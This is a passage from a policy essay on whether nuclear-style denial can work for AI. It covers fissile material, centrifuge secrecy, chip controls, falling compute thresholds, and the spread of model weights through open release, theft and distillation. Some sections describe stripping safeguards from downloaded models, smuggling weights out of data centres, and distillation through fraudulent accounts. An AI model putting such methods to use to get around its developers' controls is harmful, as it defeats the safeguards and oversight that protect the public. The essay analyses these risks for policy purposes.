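The Manhattan Project had spent its money in similar proportions. It cost about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that about 80 per cent went on the plants that produced fissile material and 4 per cent on Los Alamos. The site-by-site figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* are consistent with his. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed its scientists but that they could not have built it alone. Wellerstein explains the German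 failure in the same way. German physicists made mistakes, but their understanding was not far behind, and Germany never started an industrial programme.

Fissile material is hard to make. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the rest of natural uranium, so separating it takes a specialized industry. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in reactors. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

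Making fissile material delayed the Soviet project even though the government had a stolen design. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, first promised a bomb in 1947. Problems with plutonium production closed the first production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants made no highly enriched uranium until 1951. By then more than 600,000 people were working on the programme. About half of them were looking for uranium or mining it, and roughly 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made fissile material.

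The need for fissile material also means that nobody can copy a finished bomb the way they can copy a blueprint. If a state stole a bomb, its scientists might learn how it worked by taking it apart, but they would need as much fissile material again to build a second one. A government that shared its material with another would have less left for itself. So each new nuclear state has had to find its own supply, which outsiders can try to block, count or destroy.

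A production plant is different, because it goes on making material. The barrier therefore depended on how hard it was to build one.

### Keeping the centrifuge secret

American enrichment plants of the 1950s were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity, so few countries could afford one and none could easily hide one. A plant using gas centrifuges could be small, cheap to run and hard to find. The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges but gave up because they kept breaking down. After the war, Soviet officials set captured German and Austrian scientists to work on them, with much better results. The Soviet Union let one of these scientists, Gernot Zippe, go home in the 1950s, and the Atomic Energy Commission hired him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. Much of the centrifuge technology that the United States then wanted to keep secret had come from him.

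In February 1960, analysts at Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory for the government, estimated how long other countries would need to make bomb material with centrifuges. They concluded that it would in general "not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives their estimates and the revised ones they made in 1964. The 1964 estimates are more useful for judging secrecy because they separate countries that had some technical knowledge of American work from those that did not.

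| Type of country | Examples given in 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate without knowledge of US work | 1964 estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | About 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | About 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | About 8 years, with an industrial country's help | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

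By this estimate, keeping American work secret would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two. For the poorest countries, the estimate does not separate the effect of knowledge from that of the advisers and equipment they would also have needed. A government contractor made these guesses before the United States had run centrifuges on a large scale. But they are close to Dean's guess about Fuchs, and together the two are the best available figures for how much time nuclear secrecy gained.

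The United States could not keep the centrifuge secret by itself. West German and Dutch researchers were developing it openly, hoping to make fuel for power reactors, and a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to do the same. Occupation authorities in West Germany had already blocked a sale of three centrifuges to Brazil in 1954, according to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015). In the summer of 1960 American diplomats asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their new centrifuge research, and over the following months the four governments reached what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement.

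No one involved expected much of the plan to keep centrifuge technology secret. British experts pointed out that scientists had already published enough for someone to build inefficient centrifuges that would still be good enough to make a bomb. The West Germans feared that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme. John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission and the plan's main sponsor, told a congressional committee that controlling the secret might be "an almost entirely impossible thing", but that it was "worth trying". Then someone leaked the talks to a trade publication, and in October 1960 the *New York Times* put the centrifuge on its front page, so the attempt at secrecy drew attention to the technology.

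Even so, the agreement seems to have slowed the spread of centrifuge technology for a while. By late 1966 only 495 Americans held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for the older enrichment method and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. Only a handful of countries used centrifuges industrially until the mid-1970s, when the metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole Dutch designs for Pakistan. Secrecy does not fully explain those fifteen years of limited spread, because other countries were by then developing centrifuges on their own.

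### Whether the material barrier still holds

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, thinks the barrier has largely gone. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries and previously secret American and British assessments. Kemp concludes that the basic machine of the 1960s is "within reach of nearly all states", without foreign help or any goods that exporters could withhold. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries had succeeded with few people and modest technical resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly agrees with Kemp. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he counts thirteen of twenty countries that succeeded without outside help.

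The details of these programmes make the claim easier to believe. In a 2025 MIT lecture, Kemp said that countries had needed about 24 months on average to go from nothing to a technology ready for a plant. The slowest, Australia, took about six years, with engineers who had no experience in the field and a staff that never exceeded six. Secrecy also gives a country more time to build. American intelligence did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after the first Soviet centrifuge plant opened, and it missed China's programme for about 21 years.

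Outsiders sometimes failed to look for nuclear programmes because they overestimated the technical barrier. According to a Wilson Center summary, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis has argued that the programmes in Iran, North Korea and Libya went unnoticed for so long because, until the mid-1990s, most Western experts thought centrifuges were too complex for such countries. The CIA had made much the same mistake about Soviet uranium.

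Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary engineering became good enough to build centrifuges. If he is right, technical difficulty cannot explain why so few states have built a bomb since. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries that could build one have not. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built weapons. He thinks that most of these governments valued their economic and security ties more than a bomb, especially when no one was threatening them, and that international disapproval of nuclear weapons also played a part. He wants governments to address the threats and the desire for status that make a state want a weapon, and to stop believing that they can "control the destiny of nations by regulating access to technology."

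The best evidence against him comes from states that did want a weapon. Few of the bomb projects that Hymans dates to 1970 or later succeeded. If developing a centrifuge takes two years, Iraq should have had a bomb long before the 1991 war, and Libya, which bought much of its equipment from Khan's network, should have had one by the 1990s.

Part of the gap arises because Kemp and Hymans measured different things. Kemp's 24 months end when a country has a technology that it could use in a plant. Hymans also counts the time it then takes to build the plant, run it long enough to accumulate material, and make a weapon. Keeping centrifuges running is a separate skill. Kemp said in the lecture that Japan had built a large enrichment capacity and that almost all of it broke after a while, and he put Brazil in the same category. A poorer state with an impatient dictator will probably have more trouble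 than Japan did.

The two lists also contain different kinds of country. Kemp's includes well-run industrial states such as Australia, Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but did not build a bomb. Most of the states on Hymans's later list wanted a bomb, and many managed their scientists badly. Kemp concedes that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their own institutions, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. He does not propose abolishing the controls, which still hinder states seeking better centrifuges or other routes to fissile material.

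This evidence suggests that the material barrier now mainly delays states that want a bomb, and that the delay is longest for governments that run research badly. For a state like Japan the delay is probably short, and whether it builds a bomb depends mainly on whether its government wants one. Kemp's conclusion therefore fits the capable states better than it fits Libya. The small number of nuclear states doesn't prove that the barrier is high, because few of the governments best able to cross it have tried.

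### When the dangerous part is information

The nuclear record gives a rough idea of how long secrecy can protect a technology whose dangerous part is information. Dean and Union Carbide guessed that secrecy would delay countries that already had capable scientists and engineers by one to three years. Many advocates of AI nonproliferation said they wanted about that much lead time when Toner pressed them. Such a delay would mainly help a government that had a plan for the time, rather than one that expected the secret to hold.

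Such delays are short partly because rivals can make the same discoveries themselves. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, published a paper on nuclear chain reactions after wondering whether he should. He and a colleague built on it to persuade the British government that a bomb was possible, and two physicists in the Soviet Union used it to make their own calculation of how much material a bomb would take. When several competent groups are working on the same problem, a solution stays secret at most until another group finds it, however good the security. Once one group publicly shows that the problem can be solved, the others have more reason to try.

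Commercial value also shortens the delay. The centrifuge was easiest to protect while a few hundred people needed to know about it, and firms and researchers who hoped to sell reactor fuel pushed to open it up. A technology that companies want to sell to millions of customers has many more people working on it and can leak from many more places.

The damage from a leak depends on how much work the thief still has to do. The Soviet government had Fuchs's description of the bomb by 1945 and still needed four years and a huge workforce of miners and builders. Even with Khan's stolen designs, Pakistan had years of buying and building to do. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has almost nothing left to build and needs little of the tacit knowledge that went into making them. Denying access therefore depends entirely on secrecy, and one leaked copy can make the model available to everyone.

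Denying access can still work after information leaks, but only if everyone must complete a physical step before they can use the information. That step has to be expensive or slow, and someone other than the user has to be able to control it. Producing fissile material was such a step for decades, until centrifuges made it cheaper. For AI, the most likely equivalent is obtaining advanced chips.

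## Chips as the scarce input: how far they resemble fissile material

Much of what goes into an AI model is information, such as data and training methods, which a developer cannot take back once it is published or stolen. Chips are different because two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) probably contains the first full comparison of chips and fissile material, based on how each is produced and used. Miners dig uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants enrich it to reactor or bomb grade. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that ends up below or above some level of ability. Each step in both chains is slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could in principle watch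 it. The paper therefore suggests that governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre much as they track uranium, with serial numbers, registers and inspections.

Two other papers took the idea further. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the goal of compute security is to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between a model's compute and its benchmark scores. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reuses the diagram of the two chains and proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on today's export controls.

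Sastry and colleagues point out in a footnote that chips are an inexact match for fissile material. Chips process data, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This comparison is less encouraging, because Kemp found that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s is now within reach of nearly all states. The trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium, but it is a file that people can copy, and even perfect control of chips would not control it.

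### Six properties compared

| Property | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of production | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls | One company makes the essential machines, and one makes most of the chips |
| Ease of detection | Gives off radiation, which detectors can pick up at a border | No radiation, though a large data centre is hard to hide |
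| Whether use consumes it | Yes, each bomb needs its own material | No, the same chips can train one model after another |
| Ageing | Stays fit for weapons for decades | Falls behind newer chips within a few years |
| Harmless uses | Few for weapons-grade material | Almost all uses |
| Whether a fixed amount marks danger | Yes, roughly: 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium | No, the amount needed for a given ability falls every year |

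The supply of chips is more concentrated than that of the nuclear goods, which makes it easier to control. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia has held more than 90 per cent of the market for AI processors used in data centres. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and it spent decades and billions of dollars developing them.

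Chips are harder to detect than fissile material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this first among the limits of the analogy, because border guards can detect nuclear material passively but have no such way to find a chip. A large cluster is easier to spot. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model when they wrote, draw more than 25 megawatts. A satellite photograph can show the building but not what the machines inside are computing, and most large data centres hold ordinary computers.

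Because training does not consume chips, a country that obtains them once can keep using them, as it could with centrifuges. But chips become outdated quickly. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that growth continued, a stock equal to today's world capacity would be less than 3 per cent of the total in three years.

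Chips become outdated, which helps to keep rivals away from the frontier. A state that hid 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before a ban could still make a bomb from it decades later, while a state that hoarded chips would fall behind unless it kept getting new ones. Ageing helps less against attackers who only need a fixed level of capability. An old chip still performs as many operations as when it was new, and better methods get more out of each operation, so the same hoard can train more capable models every year.

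The harmless uses of chips are the biggest practical obstacle to treating them like uranium. Power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, so a state that makes 90 per cent uranium raises suspicion. Chips have no equivalent of an enrichment level, and the same ones can answer customers' questions, search for new drugs or train a dangerous model. Most of their work is running existing models. Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business estimated that share at 80 to 90 per cent around 2020. However, data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so governments could control them without regulating phones and laptops.

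### Why no fixed quantity of compute marks danger

Inspectors can plan around the IAEA's significant quantities, since a missing gram of highly enriched uranium matters much less than a missing 25 kilograms. The figures have stayed the same for decades because they rest on the physics of a chain reaction. A skilled designer can build a bomb with somewhat less, but every design needs kilograms of material. Kamel (2024) writes in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that any equivalent figure for compute "will always be a moving target" because it depends on improvements in algorithms.

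The relationship is simple to write down:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better algorithms and training data have reduced the operations needed for the same result since some reference year. Effective compute is the product of the two. If an ability requires a fixed amount of effective compute, the physical compute it requires falls as efficiency rises. If training a model with that ability takes *C* operations now and efficiency multiplies by *r* each year, it will take *C* / *rᵗ* operations after *t* years. For example, if *C* is 10²⁶ and *r* is 3, it will take 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, operations after three years.

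That threefold rate is the older standard estimate. It is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the fall at about sixfold a year, or about ninefold counting only the most efficient models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025 and projects about twentyfold for the following year.

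The next table uses these rates to estimate the hardware needed to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and to reach the same ability three years later. It uses Sastry and colleagues' figures for the H100: a peak of 990 trillion operations a second, of which a training run achieves about 30 per cent, and 10.2 kilowatts for a system of eight chips.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | Operations needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
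|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 55,000 kW |
| 2-fold | Low end of the ranges from Epoch AI and MIRI | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7,000 kW |
| 3-fold | Older standard estimate | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 | 2,000 kW |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10²³ | 200 | 260 kW |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²³ | 43 | 55 kW |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 1.3 × 10²² | 5 | 7 kW |

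As the compute required falls, the advantage in detection also disappears. A 55-megawatt data centre shows up in power contracts and satellite pictures, while 43 chips would fit in an office building.

There is some reason to doubt the figures in the bottom rows. Ho notes that a tenfold yearly rate would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs do not look that different. He thinks much of the measured gain comes from better data, including data that larger models generate. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A developer with no access to a stronger model's outputs cannot reduce its compute in the same way.

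Some of the gain from new methods also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with the older design they replaced. In its experiments, transformers needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the gain would exceed 20,000 times, though this is a long extrapolation because no experiment went beyond 10¹⁸. If it is even roughly right, an organisation with few chips gets less out of new methods than the headline rates imply.

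A simpler comparison suggests a slower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. Leaders of the field make similar guesses. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of three or four times a year, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But attackers can use published methods and learn from stronger models, so MIRI's measure of how fast followers catch up fits their situation better than a measure of new discoveries. Three to ten times a year seems a fair working range, and even a twofold rate would cut the chips needed for the run in the table by seven-eighths.

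Training runs show that a raw count of operations reveals little about a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ operations, and Grok 4 as the largest run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute.

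When Anthropic published training figures in December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with far fewer, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever training above that threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the disclosure, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Those laws impose safety duties on developers and don't deny anyone access, but a denial policy with the same threshold would have missed several of the year's best models.

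Anthropic has asked for a line at 10²⁵ operations. Lowering the line tenfold makes up for about two years of progress if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and for one year if it falls tenfold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on finding large clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is consistent with McCandlish's "most". That is an outsider's guess, and if correct, it would mainly change when the problem arises.

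Regulators could keep revising the threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts lower it whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute, and that the panel leave a wide margin for error. Sastry and colleagues want a review at least once a year. But each reduction brings more people under regulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either widen over time or begin wide. Yet the first safeguard that Sastry and colleagues recommend is to leave small-scale computing alone, to protect privacy and ordinary research. With a threshold of 1,600 chips, a regulator can widen monitoring and still leave small-scale computing alone, but with a threshold of 43 it would have to monitor university departments.

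AI also has no single compute threshold for danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A 2023 US executive order accordingly set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. According to AI Frontiers' essay, a bomb also has all-or-nothing value, since even a crude old one transforms a state's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. This contrast applies better to competition between states than to misuse, where a model's help may suddenly become enough for a novice to succeed. But nobody has found how much compute a model needs to reach that point, and the answer would be out of date within a year or two.

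Limiting models instead of chips is also difficult, because a model's ability is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this leaves out the second stage, in which the model learns to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was ahead of its o3 on pretraining loss, but o3 scored higher on an index of ability, 149 to 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

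### Whether anyone can be excluded

AI Frontiers' essay makes a more basic objection, that exporters cannot withhold any input to AI the way they can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Compute comes closest, but advanced chips have reached China despite the controls. The essay expects the few leading firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States to lose their lead eventually, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. Better algorithms can also make up for missing chips. And if models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military uses, states have little reason to stockpile the best chips.

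The essay overstates how scarce nuclear inputs are when it says the technology depends on finite raw materials that only a few places have. The Soviet Union found its own uranium, and centrifuges have since made enrichment much easier. Nuclear suppliers' control was temporary, but it still delayed some states for years, so the prospect that chip controls will not last is not by itself a reason to dismiss them. A better test is whom the controls stop while they last, and from doing what.

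The scarcity of chips keeps most of the world away from the frontier. Of all the AI computing power that has reached buyers since 2022, 72 per cent has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The world's largest AI data centre has a capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, and one of China's largest has about 7 per cent of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that, if training compute kept growing fivefold a year until 2030, developers could train the largest models with about 3,000 times more compute than they use now.

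Anthropic's small training runs are consistent with this. Kaplan played down the size of any single run but still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it on experiments, on generating data and on the later stages of training. Those experiments make the final run efficient. A company that wants to lead the field, or to serve millions of customers, still needs very many chips that few firms can make.

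Attackers don't need to run the experiments, because they can take the results from published work, and they have no customers to serve. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested this kind of small-scale use with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, without having to train anything. The model used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser. Each working attack cost about $1,000.

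The reply to AI Frontiers therefore holds for rival states and large companies, but hardly at all for a small group that wants an ability frontier models reached a few years ago. Sastry and colleagues partly concede this in their list of open questions, where they suggest that compute controls may determine when people get a given ability rather than whether they do.

Chips can still limit how much an attacker does with a model. Each copy of a large model needs its own server, so a group with a handful of chips can run only a few copies. It could rent more machines or break into someone else's, but the owners could cut it off. A shortage of chips would do little to stop a patient attacker from using one copy to design a single weapon, but it would be a much bigger obstacle to attacking ten thousand companies at once.

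## Copying: what happens to denial when the finished product is a file

Chips limit who can train a frontier model and how many copies of it an attacker can run, but they do much less to limit who can have a copy. A copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original. Sastry and colleagues group trained models with data and algorithms as goods that are easy to share and that one person can use without leaving less for others.

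Model files are large, but they fit on ordinary storage devices. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) called it by far the largest open-weight model. At one byte per weight, it fits on an external hard disk and takes a little over six hours to transfer over a one-gigabit internet connection.

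The closest nuclear parallel is A. Q. Khan's network, which sold the same centrifuge technology to more than one country. But customers such as Libya still had to build the plants and make their own material, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights already has the finished product.

A developer can lose control of a model's abilities if it publishes the weights, if someone steals them, or if a competitor distills the model.

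### Open release

Developers give away many models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, hosted more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Most are small or are variants of other models, but some come close to the frontier. On 1 September 2026, the four best models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open (Mozilla, 2026, *The State of Open Source AI*). In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to calculations in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), it matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

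According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper by Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, choose who uses the model or withdraw it. People who download the model can also remove its safeguards.

The same researchers describe benefits of making the weights available. A hospital or ministry that runs its own copy sends no data to the developer, can adapt the model to its own work, and can keep using it even if the developer changes or discontinues it. Some safety research also requires the weights.

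Governments have mostly let developers decide whether to release model weights. Between July and September 2026, Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

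An American ban on open-weight releases would have achieved little by itself. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is almost three months further behind the frontier than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Washington had blocked every American release, anyone could still have downloaded the stronger Kimi model. Nuclear exporters also had to worry about a supplier that would not cooperate, but that supplier had to build and ship something for each customer, while a company that publishes weights supplies everyone at once.

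### Theft

A developer that keeps its weights private has to guard them, and hackers sometimes get into AI companies. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from the French developer Mistral AI and threatened to leak them unless someone bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). In October criminals twice broke into the systems of Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, and took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

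A thief who stole code and data would still have to train a model with them, so the finished weights are a better target. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, study attempts to smuggle weights out of a data centre. They expect the incentive to grow as models become more capable and more expensive to develop.

The clearest public example of leaked weights is Meta's LLaMA. Early in 2023 Meta offered the models to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (Tech Newsday, 2023) reported that in March somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and from then on anyone could download them. The leak probably took no hacking, only one unreliable person among the users Meta had vetted.

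Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of fissile material. Stealing uranium reduces the owner's stock, so an accurate inventory may reveal the loss, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has them. Unless it detects the copying in its logs, it may learn of the theft only when the model turns up somewhere else.

The effect of a theft depends on the thief. An intelligence service has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, as the Soviet Union kept what Fuchs sent, so its theft adds only one holder. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on this difference between spies and other thieves, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not put it that way. Their plan for deterrence assumes that great powers can get inside each other's AI projects. They think a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most companies'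 work. Their plan for nonproliferation assumes that developers can keep weights safe. Both assumptions can hold only if security is good enough to stop terrorists and criminals but not spies.

That is a reasonable description of most security, but the spies then hold a second copy, which can also be stolen. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published files containing hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had guarded as state secrets. A month later the WannaCry attack used one of the tools to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

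### Distillation

A competitor can distil a model using only its answers, without access to its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had done this to Claude. They used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send about 16 million requests, according to a summary by the security company Aviatrix. That averages fewer than 700 requests per account, no more than a busy customer might send.

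Nobody outside those companies can say how much they gained from Claude's answers. They had data, chips and capable researchers of their own, and 16 million answers cover only part of what a frontier model can do. But Moonshot later published the strongest open-weight models of 2026. If Claude's answers improved those models, some of a closed model's abilities are now in a public file, even though nobody broke into Anthropic.

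Nuclear suppliers never had this problem, since a customer who buys electricity from a reactor learns nothing about making a bomb. An AI developer sells its model's answers, so it cannot withhold them and stay in business. It can check who its customers are, look for accounts that act together, and close them. These measures make distillation harder and probably reduce its yield, but companies can open new accounts faster than a state could build new enrichment plants.

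### How long the lead lasts

By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. He took that model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

Nuclear denial caused a longer delay than that. Secrecy alone added perhaps one to three years, and the need for fissile material added more. The three successful bomb projects of the later period took about 17 years on average, although bad management may explain some of this.

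The comparison is rough. It makes AI denial look better than it should because the nuclear figures describe how long one determined government had to wait, and when it succeeded the other governments were hardly any closer, whereas the 93-day open-weight lag is the wait for everybody. It also makes AI denial look worse than it should because governments were trying hard to stop the spread of the bomb, while the open-weight lag results from competition when few people are trying to stop release. A serious policy might lengthen that lag.

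The lag also depends on the measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. For cyber attack skills, AISI's researchers put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, which pools 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be closer to the difference users would notice.

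All of these lags are measured from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Defenders benefit from those extra months only if the developer gives them early access. Even ten months would be far too little time for the vaccines in Toner's example, though it would be plenty for her software patches.

### Why one leak is enough

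To illustrate the effect of copying, suppose that twenty states each have a 5 per cent chance of building a bomb in any given year. On average one would succeed each year (20 × 0.05 = 1), far above the historical rate of ten states in about eighty years. Even at that terrible rate, an average year would add only one nuclear state, and the other nineteen would still have to build their own bombs.

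Now suppose that twenty organisations hold a dangerous model and that each has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing or releasing it. The average number of escapes is again one a year, but a single escape supplies everyone. If *p* is each holder's yearly chance and *n* is the number of holders, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With these numbers, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and the chance over three years is about 95 per cent. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how the yearly chance changes with the number of holders and how careful they are.

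| Holders | Each has a 5% yearly chance | Each has a 1% yearly chance | Each has a 0.1% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

The formula assumes that the holders' risks are independent, so an escape from one holder doesn't change the chance of an escape from another. The nuclear average doesn't depend on this assumption, because twenty chances of 5 per cent add up to one whether or not the states influence each other. Real holders of AI models share some software and cloud companies, and staff move from one holder to another. If all the risk came from a single shared flaw, either all twenty holders would be exposed or none would, and the yearly chance of an escape would be only 5 per cent. If about half of each holder's risk came from a shared flaw, the chance would be about 41 per cent. For the same risk per holder,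 shared risks therefore make an escape less likely than the formula suggests, but any reasonable mixture of shared and independent risks leaves the chance far above 5 per cent.

Another assumption is that every loss makes the model public. If four out of five losses were thefts by intelligence services that kept the file secret, the chance of the model becoming public would be nearer the 18 per cent in the middle column, though each theft would still give another intelligence service a copy.

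Denial therefore depends heavily on the number of holders. Each of twenty holders would have to keep its own risk below about a quarter of 1 per cent a year to keep the joint risk below 5 per cent. The number grows as other developers build models with the same dangerous ability, because those models are just as useful to an attacker as a stolen copy of the first. In 2023 firms around the world built 51 notable models and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Three laboratories may be able to protect an ability in its first months, but protecting it gets much harder once twenty have it.

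### Whom denial has to stop

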